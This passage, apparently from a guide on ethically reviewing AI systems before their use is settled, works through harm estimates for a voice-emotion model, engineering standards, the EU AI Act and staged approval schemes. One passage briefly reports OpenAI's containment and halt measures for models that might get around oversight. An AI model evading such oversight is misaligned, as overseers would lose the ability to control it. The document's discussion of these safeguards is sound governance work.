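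| Serious harms | 0.2 to 6 | 50 to 1,500 | 0.3 to 9 |

The therapy service stays under the limit even on the high estimate, and the helpline exceeds it even on the low one. Whether the system exceeds the limit therefore depends on which use the developer chooses. The high estimate for each use is 30 times the low one, but the helpline has 250 times as many people as the therapy service, so the two ranges don't overlap. More precise tests of the model would narrow both ranges without moving either across the limit.

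A more accurate model could change the answer, but it would have to misread no more than one caller in 500 to bring the helpline's high estimate down to 10 serious harms. Capping the number of people served is easier. With 3,000 people, the high estimate is 9, so the reviewer can accept any use that stays within the cap and has the same error and harm rates. The cap has to cover all the developer's customers together, because ten services with 3,000 clients each could produce up to 90 serious harms.

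The calculation assumes that an error is equally dangerous in both settings, which is unlikely because a therapist has other chances to notice that a client is in trouble. The reviewer can work out how wrong the assumption would have to be to matter. On the high estimate, the therapy service would exceed the limit only if more than 1.7 percent of errors caused serious harm.

The form of the limit matters even more. Suppose the reviewer had instead set a limit of one serious harm per 1,000 people. The estimates for both uses range from one in 10,000 to three in 1,000, so better testing could show whether each use falls below that limit. A limit on the total allows a small service to harm one client in 200, while a limit on the rate lets the total grow with the number of customers. A reviewer who wants to protect both the public and each client should set both limits, and the therapy service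 would then need more testing before anyone approved it.

### What the count leaves out

The count leaves out most of the people affected by the model's errors. At least 49,500 helpline callers a year would experience an error that did them no serious harm. Some would wait longer or have to explain themselves twice, and the reviewer should describe those effects separately.

A risk rating that only counts harms leaves out other ways a system can wrong people. If a therapy service uses AI to read a client's emotions from her voice without telling her, it wrongs her even if every reading is correct. Asking for consent is harder on a crisis helpline, where callers may agree to anything to get help. If callers lose their place in the queue by refusing, the helpline can't rely on their agreement. The law may also prohibit a use regardless of how much harm is counted, as the EU's AI Act does for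 most emotion recognition at work.

The total doesn't show who bears the harm, either. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 therapy clients have a speech impairment, and all six serious harms in the high estimate happen to them. The rate is 0.3 percent for all clients but 6 percent for this group. The reviewer should ask for error rates by group before accepting any total. The reviewer should also consider who benefits, because a helpline that uses the model to reduce staffing would save money while its callers bear the risk.

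### When precaution should decide

The precautionary principle concerns decisions that people have to make before the science is settled. In the version governments adopted at Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *The Idea of Precaution* examines a more demanding version, in which people must act even if they know only that the probability of damage is greater than zero.

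Critics object that a reviewer could block any AI project by imagining a worst case, because almost every activity has some chance of ending in disaster. A strict reading of the principle would also prohibit most clinical trials, since researchers run a trial because they don't know what the drug will do.

Stirling replies that precaution is a process for examining a decision and doesn't require a ban. It can lead to monitoring, licensing, labelling, containment or compensation. Stopping one line of development helps competing lines, so Stirling describes precaution as steering innovation. Reviewers have to apply it equally to every option, including doing nothing.

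This last point is the best answer to the critics, because doing nothing can have a worst case too. Suppose 400 helpline callers a year come to serious harm under the present system because volunteers reach them too late. If the model prevented all of those harms but caused between 50 and 1,500 of its own, the yearly total could fall by 350 or rise by 1,100. A reviewer who looked only at the high estimate would miss the possibility that refusing the model leads to more serious harm than using it.

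But if every option has a bad worst case, Stirling's process doesn't tell the reviewer which to choose. The reviewer should use a narrower rule and decide by precaution only when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, somebody can explain step by step how the system could cause it, and the estimates still fall on both sides of the acceptable limit after all practical testing. Requiring an explanation excludes disasters that are merely imaginable. When all three conditions hold, the reviewer should prefer the option that is easiest to reverse, as clinical researchers do when they start by testing a new drug on a few closely watched volunteers.

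With the limit of 10 serious harms a year, neither the therapy service nor the helpline meets this test, because each estimate falls clearly on one side of the limit. A chain of clinics with 20,000 clients would meet it, because its estimate runs from 2 to 60 and the harms include suicide. The developer could begin with 3,000 of those clients and measure how often errors cause serious harm. If the model misreads up to 30 percent of people, the chain could include all 20,000 clients once the developer had shown that fewer than one error in 600 causes serious harm.

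## Stating the assumed use, and what the law infers if none is stated

The voice-emotion model stays within its limit on serious harms only if somebody caps the number of people it serves. The developer has to state that condition in writing when it sells the model, or the buyer won't know that the rating depends on the cap. Car engineers have a method for passing on such conditions, because suppliers often design a part before any manufacturer has ordered it.

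### Assessing a part before there is a car

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Suppose a supplier is developing a camera that detects pedestrians, and another company's system will apply the brakes. The figures below are illustrative.

1. The supplier assumes a setting. The camera will be in a car that travels at up to 50 km/h on dry roads and slows by 8 metres per second every second when it brakes. The camera and brakes together take half a second to react.
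2. It derives requirements from that setting. At 50 km/h the car covers about 7 metres in half a second and needs another 12 metres to stop, so the camera has to detect a pedestrian at least 19 metres away.
3. It records the assumptions and delivers them with the camera.
4. The car maker checks them against the real car when it installs the camera.

If the car can travel at 100 km/h, the check fails, because at that speed the car needs about 62 metres to react and stop, more than three times the distance the supplier designed for. The car maker can switch the function off above 50 km/h, ask for a better camera, or show that something else in the car deals with the danger. Without the supplier's record, the car maker might know only that the camera had passed a safety assessment.

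The supplier's finding is use-dependent, and the speed, road and reaction time are its assumptions of use. An AI developer can follow the same steps, but the method has a weakness that matters more for AI than for cameras.

### The electric motor

McDermid, Jia and Habli say in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that, in their experience, it is difficult to assess a part out of context. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which manufacturers could install in at least four ways. A car could have a motor for each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel. It could also have rear-wheel drive only, with either one motor on the axle or one for each rear wheel. Because the use can vary so much, they think engineers have to analyse every possible scenario, which for this motor was more complex than analysing one actual design.

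The supplier can't design the motor for the worst layout alone, because no layout is the most demanding in every respect. If a car's only motor fails, the car loses all its power, perhaps in the middle of a junction, so it needs a motor that rarely stops. If one of four motors fails, the car can keep moving but may pull to one side, so it may need motors that shut down instantly when something goes wrong. The camera is simpler, because one that detects pedestrians at 62 metres also suits every slower car.

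This is a single case, and McDermid and colleagues give no figures for the extra work. Their objection also concerns covering every layout, which a supplier doesn't have to do. The supplier can assume one or two layouts, state them, and leave manufacturers with other layouts to do their own analysis.

The method is therefore worthwhile when a single demanding setting covers most of the others, as with the camera, or when many customers will use the part in much the same way and can all reuse one analysis. It also helps when the developer would otherwise have to make design decisions with no requirements. It wastes effort if the first customer is about to sign a contract, because the engineers could soon analyse the real design.

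### General-purpose models as parts

McDermid and colleagues consider the analysis of a safety element out of context similar in concept to a capability evaluation, since both examine something before anyone knows where it will be used. But they find that AI developers' safety frameworks largely leave out the context of use. A developer that publishes only test scores skips the first and third steps of the camera supplier's method, so customers have nothing to compare with their own setting.

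McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers could also pass on general types of failure, such as "distributional shift", in which a system meets conditions unlike those in its training data. The customer's engineers would then work out how each type could occur in their own product. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since the car must be closer to read a smaller sign. McDermid and colleagues call this proposal speculative. Engineers can easily say what a pump is supposed to do and how it might deviate from that, but this is much harder for a model with no fixed task.

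A developer that relies on a second AI model to catch the first one's mistakes should state how the two models have to differ. Two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so they may fail on the same input.

The customer often can't look inside the model. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) write for engineers who use closed-source general-purpose models in safety-critical systems, such as assistants that talk to patients or software that explains a self-driving car's decisions. They warn that developing these models can be too complex for established methods, which depend on a specific context. Their approach builds on the linked safety arguments that Habli and colleagues proposed for the model and the system around it.

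A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than the motor has layouts, so its developer can't analyse them all. The developer can analyse a few, including the use it expects to be most common and the one in which a mistake would do the most damage. It should tell customers that nobody has assessed the model for any other use.

### Writing a provisional use with IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000, the standard for handling ethical concerns during design, also requires a use before it gets to risk. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition, sets out its main processes in this order:

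1. Explore the context and write a "concept of operations", which describes how people will use the system.
2. Find out which ethical values matter to stakeholders, and rank them.
3. Turn those values into requirements.
4. Design the system to deal with the risks to those values.

A further process covers transparency. Risk comes fourth because the standard treats an ethical risk as a risk to values, so the team first has to know whose values are at stake. A team that hasn't chosen a use therefore has to write a provisional one before it can begin.

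For the voice model, the team might write: "A client agrees to let the service record her weekly therapy sessions. The model estimates her mood after each one. If her mood seems to be getting worse, it alerts her therapist, who listens to the recording and decides whether to call her. The service deletes each recording within a day."

Even this short description shows that deleting recordings quickly conflicts with having a therapist check every alert, though both looked like sensible safeguards. If the client has her session on a Friday afternoon and the therapist next works on Monday, the service will have deleted the recording before anyone can listen to it. The team can keep flagged recordings until a therapist has heard them, or pay somebody to work at weekends.

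The team can then show the description to therapy clients and therapists. Clients may care most about confidentiality, and therapists about keeping their own judgement. The standard calls for traceability, which means recording the value behind each requirement and the part of the concept of operations it relates to. The rule about deleting recordings, for example, would be traced to the clients' concern for confidentiality. If the developer later chooses the crisis helpline, the team can see that this rule may still be useful but that it has to drop the therapist's check, because a caller can't wait while someone listens to a recording. The team also has to consult callers, who may care most about getting through quickly.

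A provisional use can easily become the real one without anyone deciding that it should. After discussing therapy for three months, for instance, a team may forget it was only an example. Describing two quite different uses at the start makes this less likely. It also shows which requirements the two uses share, so the developer can build those first.

### Three sample assumptions

The concept of operations is a narrative, but a later customer needs conditions it can check one at a time. A developer might write these three for the voice model.

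**"Trained professionals will use the model responsibly."** This is too vague to check. A customer could count a receptionist who has watched a ten-minute video as a trained professional, and almost any customer will think its own use is responsible. Such sentences may be popular because they always let the developer blame the user for not being responsible enough if something goes wrong.

**"A qualified therapist listens to the flagged recording before anyone contacts the client or changes her treatment, and the software logs the therapist's name and the time."** A reviewer can check this by comparing the log with the dates of calls to clients. The reviewer can't tell from the log whether the therapist listened carefully, but can tell that the condition isn't being met if the therapist spent eight seconds on a forty-minute recording.

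The statement "No customer will give a client's mood scores to her employer or insurer" is clear, but the developer can't enforce it. The developer can put the rule in the contract and cancel the account of a customer that breaks it, but it probably won't find out about the breach. Once a therapist has copied a score into an email, the developer can't control where it goes.

The reviewer can ask the developer to rewrite the first assumption and can accept the second. For the third, the reviewer should assess the harm as if the assumption were false. The assumption doesn't matter much if the result is acceptable, but otherwise the developer has to change something it controls. For example, it could design the system to show the therapist only an alert and never produce a score that would interest an insurer.

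### The intended purpose test in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on a stated use. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, while an organisation that uses the system is called a deployer. The strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, or safety components of such products. The others have an intended purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education and employment.

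Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. Regulators look for it in the instructions, the technical documentation, and the provider's advertising and public statements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the main guide to how they may apply this test. Under the draft, a system can be high-risk before anyone uses it, because the provider must classify it before putting it on the market.

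A legal classification leaves out things that an ethical review has to consider, such as misuse and human supervision. Misuse is outside the intended purpose by definition, even if the provider can foresee it. Human supervision doesn't change the intended purpose, and the European Commission explains that a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to be involved. For example, having a therapist check every alert makes the voice model safer but doesn't change its legal category.

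A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't cover a system that profiles people, as one that tracks a client's moods probably does. A provider also can't avoid the category by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. If the parts together influence a decision about somebody, the Commission would treat them as one system, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

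### Systems offered for any purpose

The test is harder to apply to a product that a company offers for any purpose. Suppose a developer advertises its text summariser as suitable "for any document, in any organisation" and never mentions recruitment. An employer could still use it to summarise and compare job applications, and assessing job applicants is on the list of high-risk uses.

Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, regulators would deem its intended purpose to include them. This applies especially when the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as recruitment is for a summariser. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the provider's material promotes it, for example if the website shows a recruiter reading summaries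 of CVs. The provider has to describe the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

Lawyers differ on how much this changes. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) starts from the position that the user of a multi-purpose tool decides its purpose, and so may take on the provider's duties. But the firm thinks the draft "effectively creates a presumption" that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which providers may find hard to rebut. WSGR Data Advisor, published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, says only that regulators "may" deem a system's purpose to include high-risk uses, and advises providers to avoid language that promotes those uses. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) points out that the guidelines don't alter the legal framework.

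DLA Piper's stronger reading is closer to the Commission's wording, "will be deemed". A court might still reject the Commission's position, since the Act defines the purpose by what the provider specifies, and this developer specified nothing about recruitment. The Commission could reply that advertising is part of the specification, and that "any document" includes a job application. That reply is persuasive for the summariser, but less so for a company that publishes only a technical description and makes no promises.

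The outcome of this dispute determines who has to do the assessment. If the developer's silence counts as including recruitment, the developer has to assess that use before selling the summariser, but if the employer sets the purpose, the employer has to do it. Either would need information from the other, because the developer knows more about the model and the employer knows more about the jobs.

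The draft also gives developers a good reason to exclude high-risk uses in writing. Customers benefit if the exclusion is followed in practice, but it may be only another assumption that the developer can't enforce. If employers will obviously try the summariser on job applications, an ethical reviewer should examine the consequences of that use whatever the contract says.

### A ban based on foreseeable results

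EU lawmakers no longer rely on the stated purpose alone for one kind of harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to ban systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes. A company that sells a general image generator therefore can't defend itself by saying it never intended anyone to make such pictures. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to produce such material.

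An image model can't detect whether the person in a picture has consented, but the new rule requires the provider to take precautions before knowing who will use the system. The lawmakers list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of misuse. They state that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical capability. This approach is close to O'Keefe's view that a safeguard on the model can make sense even when the harm depends on the setting.

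### Which rules apply now

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the consultation on them closed in the summer. The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These are the dates that matter most for a system whose use is undecided:

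| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The original bans, including emotion recognition at work and in education | February 2025 |
| The ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The lawmakers said the delay was partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then. The Code of Practice covers the separate duties of developers of general-purpose models.

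A system placed on the market before a cut-off date in the Act can stay there without meeting the high-risk rules, unless its design changes significantly. An ethical reviewer shouldn't treat this exemption as a reason to wait, because a badly designed recruitment tool can harm applicants as much in 2026 as in 2028.

### Emotion recognition in different settings

The legal position can depend heavily on the setting, as it does for the voice model. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as their voice or face. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists it as banned in workplaces and educational institutions and as high-risk elsewhere. The ban exempts uses for medical or safety reasons.

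The table applies these rules to six cases. The European Commission discusses four of them in its draft guidelines. The other two, about the employees and the school, follow from the ban.

| Use | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A call centre infers from customers' voices whether they are angry | High-risk, even if it only wants statistics |
| The call centre infers its employees' moods from the same calls | Banned, unless it is for medical or safety reasons |
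| A school infers from pupils' faces whether they are bored | Banned, with the same exception |
| A smartwatch infers its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate | High-risk, even if only the wearer sees the result |
| A car detects that its driver is falling asleep | Not emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state |
| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile on camera | Not emotion recognition, because nobody infers a feeling from the smile |

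The first two cases could involve the same model and the same phone call. A developer can lawfully sell a voice model for use with customers, but an employer that uses it on its own staff breaks the law. Use on customers' voices only is therefore an essential assumption, and it is much easier to check if the software records the two sides of a call separately.

The therapy service and the crisis helpline would both be high-risk, although the estimate of serious harm was 250 times as high for the helpline. The helpline might also fall under a separate entry on sorting emergency calls. The legal category determines which duties apply, but it doesn't replace a rating of the harm.

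A program that infers anger from tenants' letters falls outside the definition because written text isn't biometric data, although a tenant might object to it just as strongly. The Commission expresses serious concerns about the science behind emotion recognition in general. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person doesn't always express them the same way. A reviewer who doubts that the voice model works should settle that question before spending much time on its legal category.

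### When a deployer changes the purpose

Suppose a company sells software that measures how loudly and quickly people speak, to help them practise giving talks. Detecting a raised voice isn't emotion recognition in itself. A call centre then uses the measurements to infer which customers are angry and put them through to a person. This new purpose is high-risk, even though the software hasn't changed.

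Under Article 25 of the Act, the call centre becomes the provider, so it has to carry out the assessment and meet the other duties for high-risk systems. The company that made the software is no longer the provider of that particular system.

The call centre probably knows little about how the software works, so the Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failures, and to give the call centre access for testing and enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies. The car maker needs very similar things from the camera supplier.

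The original provider doesn't have to cooperate or hand over its documentation, however, if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps a developer out of the high-risk category can therefore leave the next assessor with very little information. The lawmakers may have thought it unfair to make a company help a customer that ignored its instructions. But the callers whose moods the software misreads had no part in the customer's decision, and they are worse off if the assessor has to guess.

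Article 25 of the Act also requires companies that supply a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access they will give. It isn't obvious how this rule applies to a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article. Since these duties don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, a buyer should ask for the documentation in the contract rather than rely on the Act.

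Moving the voice model from therapy to a helpline is different because the model was already high-risk. An organisation that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system also becomes its provider. The Act's definition includes changes to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, so the helpline would probably have to reassess the model.

Many changes of purpose trigger none of these rules. If a private landlord starts using the letter summariser to decide which leases to renew, the new use doesn't seem to match any entry in Annex III. Nobody would become a new provider, and the Act wouldn't require anyone to repeat the assessment. Under an ethical review, the landlord should still repeat it, because the landlord chose the new use and is the only party certain to know about it. The developer can make this more likely by requiring customers in the contract to report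 any new use before it starts.

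## Issuing a partial review and reopening it

The landlord who starts using a letter summariser for a new purpose can tell that the old assessment no longer applies only if somebody wrote down what it covered. If some questions were still open, that document is a partial review. It states which questions the reviewer has answered, on what assumptions, and what remains unknown. A buyer must be able to read it in a few minutes, and a later reviewer must be able to check whether it still holds.

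### What to write down

The review starts by stating which version of the system and which candidate uses the reviewer examined. It then lists the evidence, including anything the reviewer asked for and did not get, because readers may otherwise assume that a missing test went well. Use-independent and use-dependent findings need separate entries so a buyer can see which assumptions to check. Each open question needs a deadline and somebody to answer it.

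The reviewer then decides what the developer may do now. The permission should cover a particular step, such as a trial or a training run, and never the system as a whole. To judge whether a step is small enough, the reviewer can suppose that each open question has a bad answer. If the step would have seriously harmed someone before the answer was known, the developer has to wait or choose a smaller step.

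For example, it may be unclear whether therapists will stop listening for themselves once a voice-emotion model sends them alerts. If they stop, a trial with live alerts could leave a client without help. A silent trial avoids that danger because the model analyses sessions but therapists never see the results.

The remaining entries help prevent people from relying on the review after its evidence is out of date. The review should list events that would reopen it, such as a new version of the model. It also needs an expiry date, because some changes, such as users' growing reliance on a system, are too gradual to count as events. Finally, it should name a responsible person with the power to stop the work.

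### A specimen for the voice-emotion model

The details below are illustrative. The developer has trained the model but has no customers yet, and the estimate of harm is for a service capped at 3,000 people.

| Entry | Partial review, 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 2.1, for use in therapy services. The reviewer did not assess a crisis helpline or any other use. |
| Evidence | Consent forms, tests on 4,000 recordings, and interviews with six therapists and a clients' group. The developer had no recordings of real therapy sessions. |
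| Use-independent finding | Everyone in the training recordings agreed to research. Nobody agreed to a commercial product. |
| Use-dependent finding | The high estimate is 9 serious harms a year, against a limit of 10. This assumes that all customers together serve at most 3,000 adults a year, that the model misreads at most 30 percent of them, and that at most 1 percent of errors cause serious harm. |
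| Open questions | How often would an error cause serious harm? Does the model misread clients with speech impairments more often? The clinical director will report on both by 1 May 2027. Will therapists rely too heavily on alerts? Only a later trial can answer this. |
| Permitted now | One silent trial with 300 consenting adults at one therapy service, including 50 with a speech impairment. |
| Not permitted | Sale, live alerts, or any use on helpline callers, employees or pupils. |
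| Reopen if | The developer changes the model, connects it to another tool or proposes a new use; a recording leaks; or the model misreads more than 30 percent of clients. |
| Expires | 7 June 2027. The trial stops then unless a reviewer has issued a new version. |
| Responsible | The developer's clinical director, who has signed this page and can stop the trial. |

After the trial, independent clinicians would go through the model's errors and judge what would have happened if a therapist had trusted each one. Their judgements would be rough, but better than the guesses behind the present estimate. Even a perfect trial wouldn't allow the developer to sell this version, because the people in the recordings agreed only to their use in research. The developer would have to ask them for new consent or train a new model on other recordings.

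### How institutions approve in stages

Under 45 CFR 46.118, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a US agency can award a grant to a project that has no definite plans for involving human subjects, for instance because the researchers first have to build an instrument. They can spend the grant on building it, but unless the research is exempt, they can't involve human subjects until an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects research participants, has reviewed and approved the project. A related rule, which Michigan State University quotes in its research manual, requires the institution to certify that approval before the research starts.

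The rule works well because it forbids only the activity that nobody has assessed. But an IRB looks only at risks to participants. Under US regulations, it should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* points out. For example, an IRB could approve the silent trial of the voice model without asking how the model might later affect helpline callers.

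A group of Stanford scholars set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to cover this gap. Researchers applying for a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) attach a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science then comments on the proposals that HAI wants to fund. HAI makes the final decision but doesn't release the money until the process is complete.

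In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021). It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. By November 2024, it had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common risks were bias, in 80 percent of HAI's projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61 percent. The statement was still compulsory in the grant round that closed in August 2026.

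In a survey about the first year's small grants, 58 percent of the researchers who replied thought the ESR had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 percent. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change they had made, and one of them was considering rebuilding the project around privacy. There was no comparison group, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, so these figures are only modest evidence that the ESR changes research.

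One of the first projects resembled the voice model. Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to sense people's stress at work, and acknowledged that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance. When the panel asked what they would do about this, they described how they would protect their data, which didn't deal with what might happen once a company sold the technology. They then promised to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, and the panel thought this was enough for the level of risk. But an employer could buy a stress sensor without reading the papers, so a partial review could have added that any plan to license the technology to a company would reopen the review.

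The UK Ministry of Defence requires assessment at more points. Under its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), teams must assess ethical risk at the outset, and again whenever a material change to the project's scope or outputs suggests that the risk has changed. The same ethical principles apply however immature the technology is. *The UK's AI Principles*, a discussion card for defence teams, advises them to begin "even at the discovery phase".

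The rating determines who must approve the project. A minor or moderate risk can stay within one part of the department, while a critical one goes to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. If the risks become unacceptable, the team must halt development or deployment until it can manage them.

This arrangement works less well for early projects because the rating measures the risk that would remain if all the safeguards were in place and working as intended. At the discovery phase nobody has built them, so a team could avoid senior scrutiny by promising safeguards that it never delivers. A reviewer can guard against this by rating the project with and without the safeguards, and by listing each promised safeguard as an assumption.

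*Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides OpenAI's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI trains models in isolated environments with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model has to pass a review before staff can use it, and another before release. While only staff have access, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, the safeguards must also address misuse by the public.

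The number of people exposed grows only after each review, but the reviews need not be equally thorough. Under its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI applies its process for the gravest risks to models it has released. It applies that process to models used only by staff just "in some cases", for risks that involve getting around oversight.

| Approval | What it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
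| 45 CFR 46.118 | Receiving a grant and doing preparatory work | Involving human subjects before an IRB has approved the project |
| ESR | Receiving the grant and doing the research | Receiving the money before the process is complete |
| Ministry of Defence | Continuing the project as assessed | Continuing after a material change without a new assessment, or while the risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI, research | Training and testing in isolation | Use by staff before a review |
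| OpenAI, staff use | Monitored use inside the company | Release before a further review |

The ESR's permission is the broadest. Once HAI has paid a grant, the panel loses its main means of influence, although how the project will be used may still be undecided.

### When people quote a partial review as clearance

A salesperson might truthfully tell a therapy service that the voice model "has passed an ethics review" when the review permitted only a silent trial. Mentioning the approval without saying what it allowed is the sign of this failure.

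Researchers have an incentive to quote approvals loosely. In the Stanford survey, 73 percent agreed that the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely, as did everyone the panel had asked to respond. One interviewee asked whether a project "certified" by the ESR was ethically sound, and noted that the panel would face no consequences if the project turned out to be harmful. Bernstein and colleagues say the panel supported projects because they had suitable plans for reducing the risks, not because they were free of risk, but a press release could easily omit this distinction.

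The simplest remedy is to put the limit in the title, for example "Permission for one silent trial, until 7 June 2027", so that anyone who cites the document by name has to mention the limit. The reviewer should also avoid scores and badges, which people can copy without the conditions. The Ministry of Defence goes further and declines to list systems that comply with its policies, arguing that any concept can succeed or fail ethically depending on choices made at any point in its life. These precautions take almost no effort, but there is no good evidence yet that they change what buyers believe.

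### When assumptions get lost

Suppose the developer later gets permission to sell the voice model, and then the manager who knew about the cap of 3,000 clients leaves. Her successor signs contracts with three therapy services, each with 2,500 clients. Each service is below the cap, so none notices that together they exceed it.

An early sign of trouble is that the new manager has the review on file but can't say what it assumes. The Ministry of Defence addresses this through its Responsible AI Senior Officers. When one part of the department transfers an AI system to another, the outgoing officer must make sure that the recipient has set up proper accountability, and the incoming officer must "understand and accept the risk" of using the system. Being personally responsible for that decision gives the incoming officer a reason to read the review, and the officer can refuse to accept the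 risk.

A company can do the same by having the new manager write next to each assumption how she will keep it true. Some assumptions shouldn't depend on anyone's memory. For example, the developer's ordering system could block any contract that would take the total above 3,000 clients.

The ministry's rule is too recent to show whether signatures prevent such losses. A covering note from November 2024 describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The Ministry of Defence's 2025 progress report, *Laying the Groundwork*, describes work to put the right governance, training and risk management in place.

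### When a new use triggers no new review

People may also know the assumptions but not realise that a new use departs from them. For example, a therapy service's clients may have agreed to let the model analyse only their therapy sessions. The service might then start running it on calls to its appointments desk, thinking this is covered because the callers are the same clients. The service's usage records may show the change before anyone reports it, because the recordings suddenly become much shorter.

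When the ministry buys civilian robots and autonomous systems for military use, the team must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the system was designed for and those it will meet in defence, and then test for any drop in performance. A reviewer could write a similar delta for a crisis helpline. The calls are shorter and noisier than therapy sessions, the caller may be a stranger, and no therapist will see her the following week. For each difference, somebody has to redo a test or a finding.

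Somebody still has to decide whether a change is big enough to matter, and the people who notice it first are usually those who want to make it. Applicants to Horizon 2020, an earlier EU research programme, listed their own ethics issues, but staff at the European Research Council generally checked even proposals that raised no immediate issue, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Similarly, as a partial solution, someone outside the product team could check a sample of the changes that the team considers minor.

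One Stanford team reopened its own review. The researchers were developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the ESR panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the ESR for more help. The ESR then began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Reopening a review can be useful, but this team did it voluntarily, and a less careful team might not have.

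An update needs to reopen only the findings that depend on what changed. If every small update reopened the whole review, developers would soon stop reporting updates. For example, when a developer retrains a voice model on the same recordings, somebody has to repeat the accuracy tests, but the finding about the speakers' consent stands.

### When early approval creates momentum

By the end of the silent trial, the developer will have hired staff, and the therapy service may have told its clients about the new tool. A reviewer who then says no will seem to be wasting everyone's work. One sign of this pressure is that people start discussing a start date for the next stage before they have the results that are supposed to decide whether it goes ahead.

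A project can become hard to change even before its first review. One Stanford interviewee thought the panel's comments might have changed the project, but the researchers had already collected the data in question.

The best protection is to agree in advance what result would stop the project, and to have someone who didn't approve the first stage decide on the second. Paying for each stage separately also helps. HAI's small grants last a year, so HAI could hold back part of the money until the researchers show that they have kept their ethics commitments. In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for annual grant reports to include an update on each project's ethics statement. The call for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications but doesn't mention the ethics commitments, though the ESR may follow them up separately.

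Some evidence suggests that a body with real authority can resist momentum, even when a lot of money is at stake. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company's restructuring. The group calls this "limited evidence" that the oversight works, and a delay is also easier to request than a cancellation.

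### When nobody answers the open questions

The clearest sign that nobody is working on an open question is that only its date changes from one version of a review to the next. The ESR's first year shows how easily a question can be left with nobody responsible for answering it. In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned, but 18 of those 26 passed without the researchers having to respond. Most of the 18 were probably low-risk, and their researchers did receive the panel's comments.

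In one such case, researchers building models to interpret satellite images argued that authoritarian governments had little need for their work, because those governments could already collect the data for their own models. The panel pointed out that this assumed other datasets would stay more attractive to those governments. It made some suggestions but didn't ask for a reply. In a partial review, somebody would have to check that assumption by a set date.

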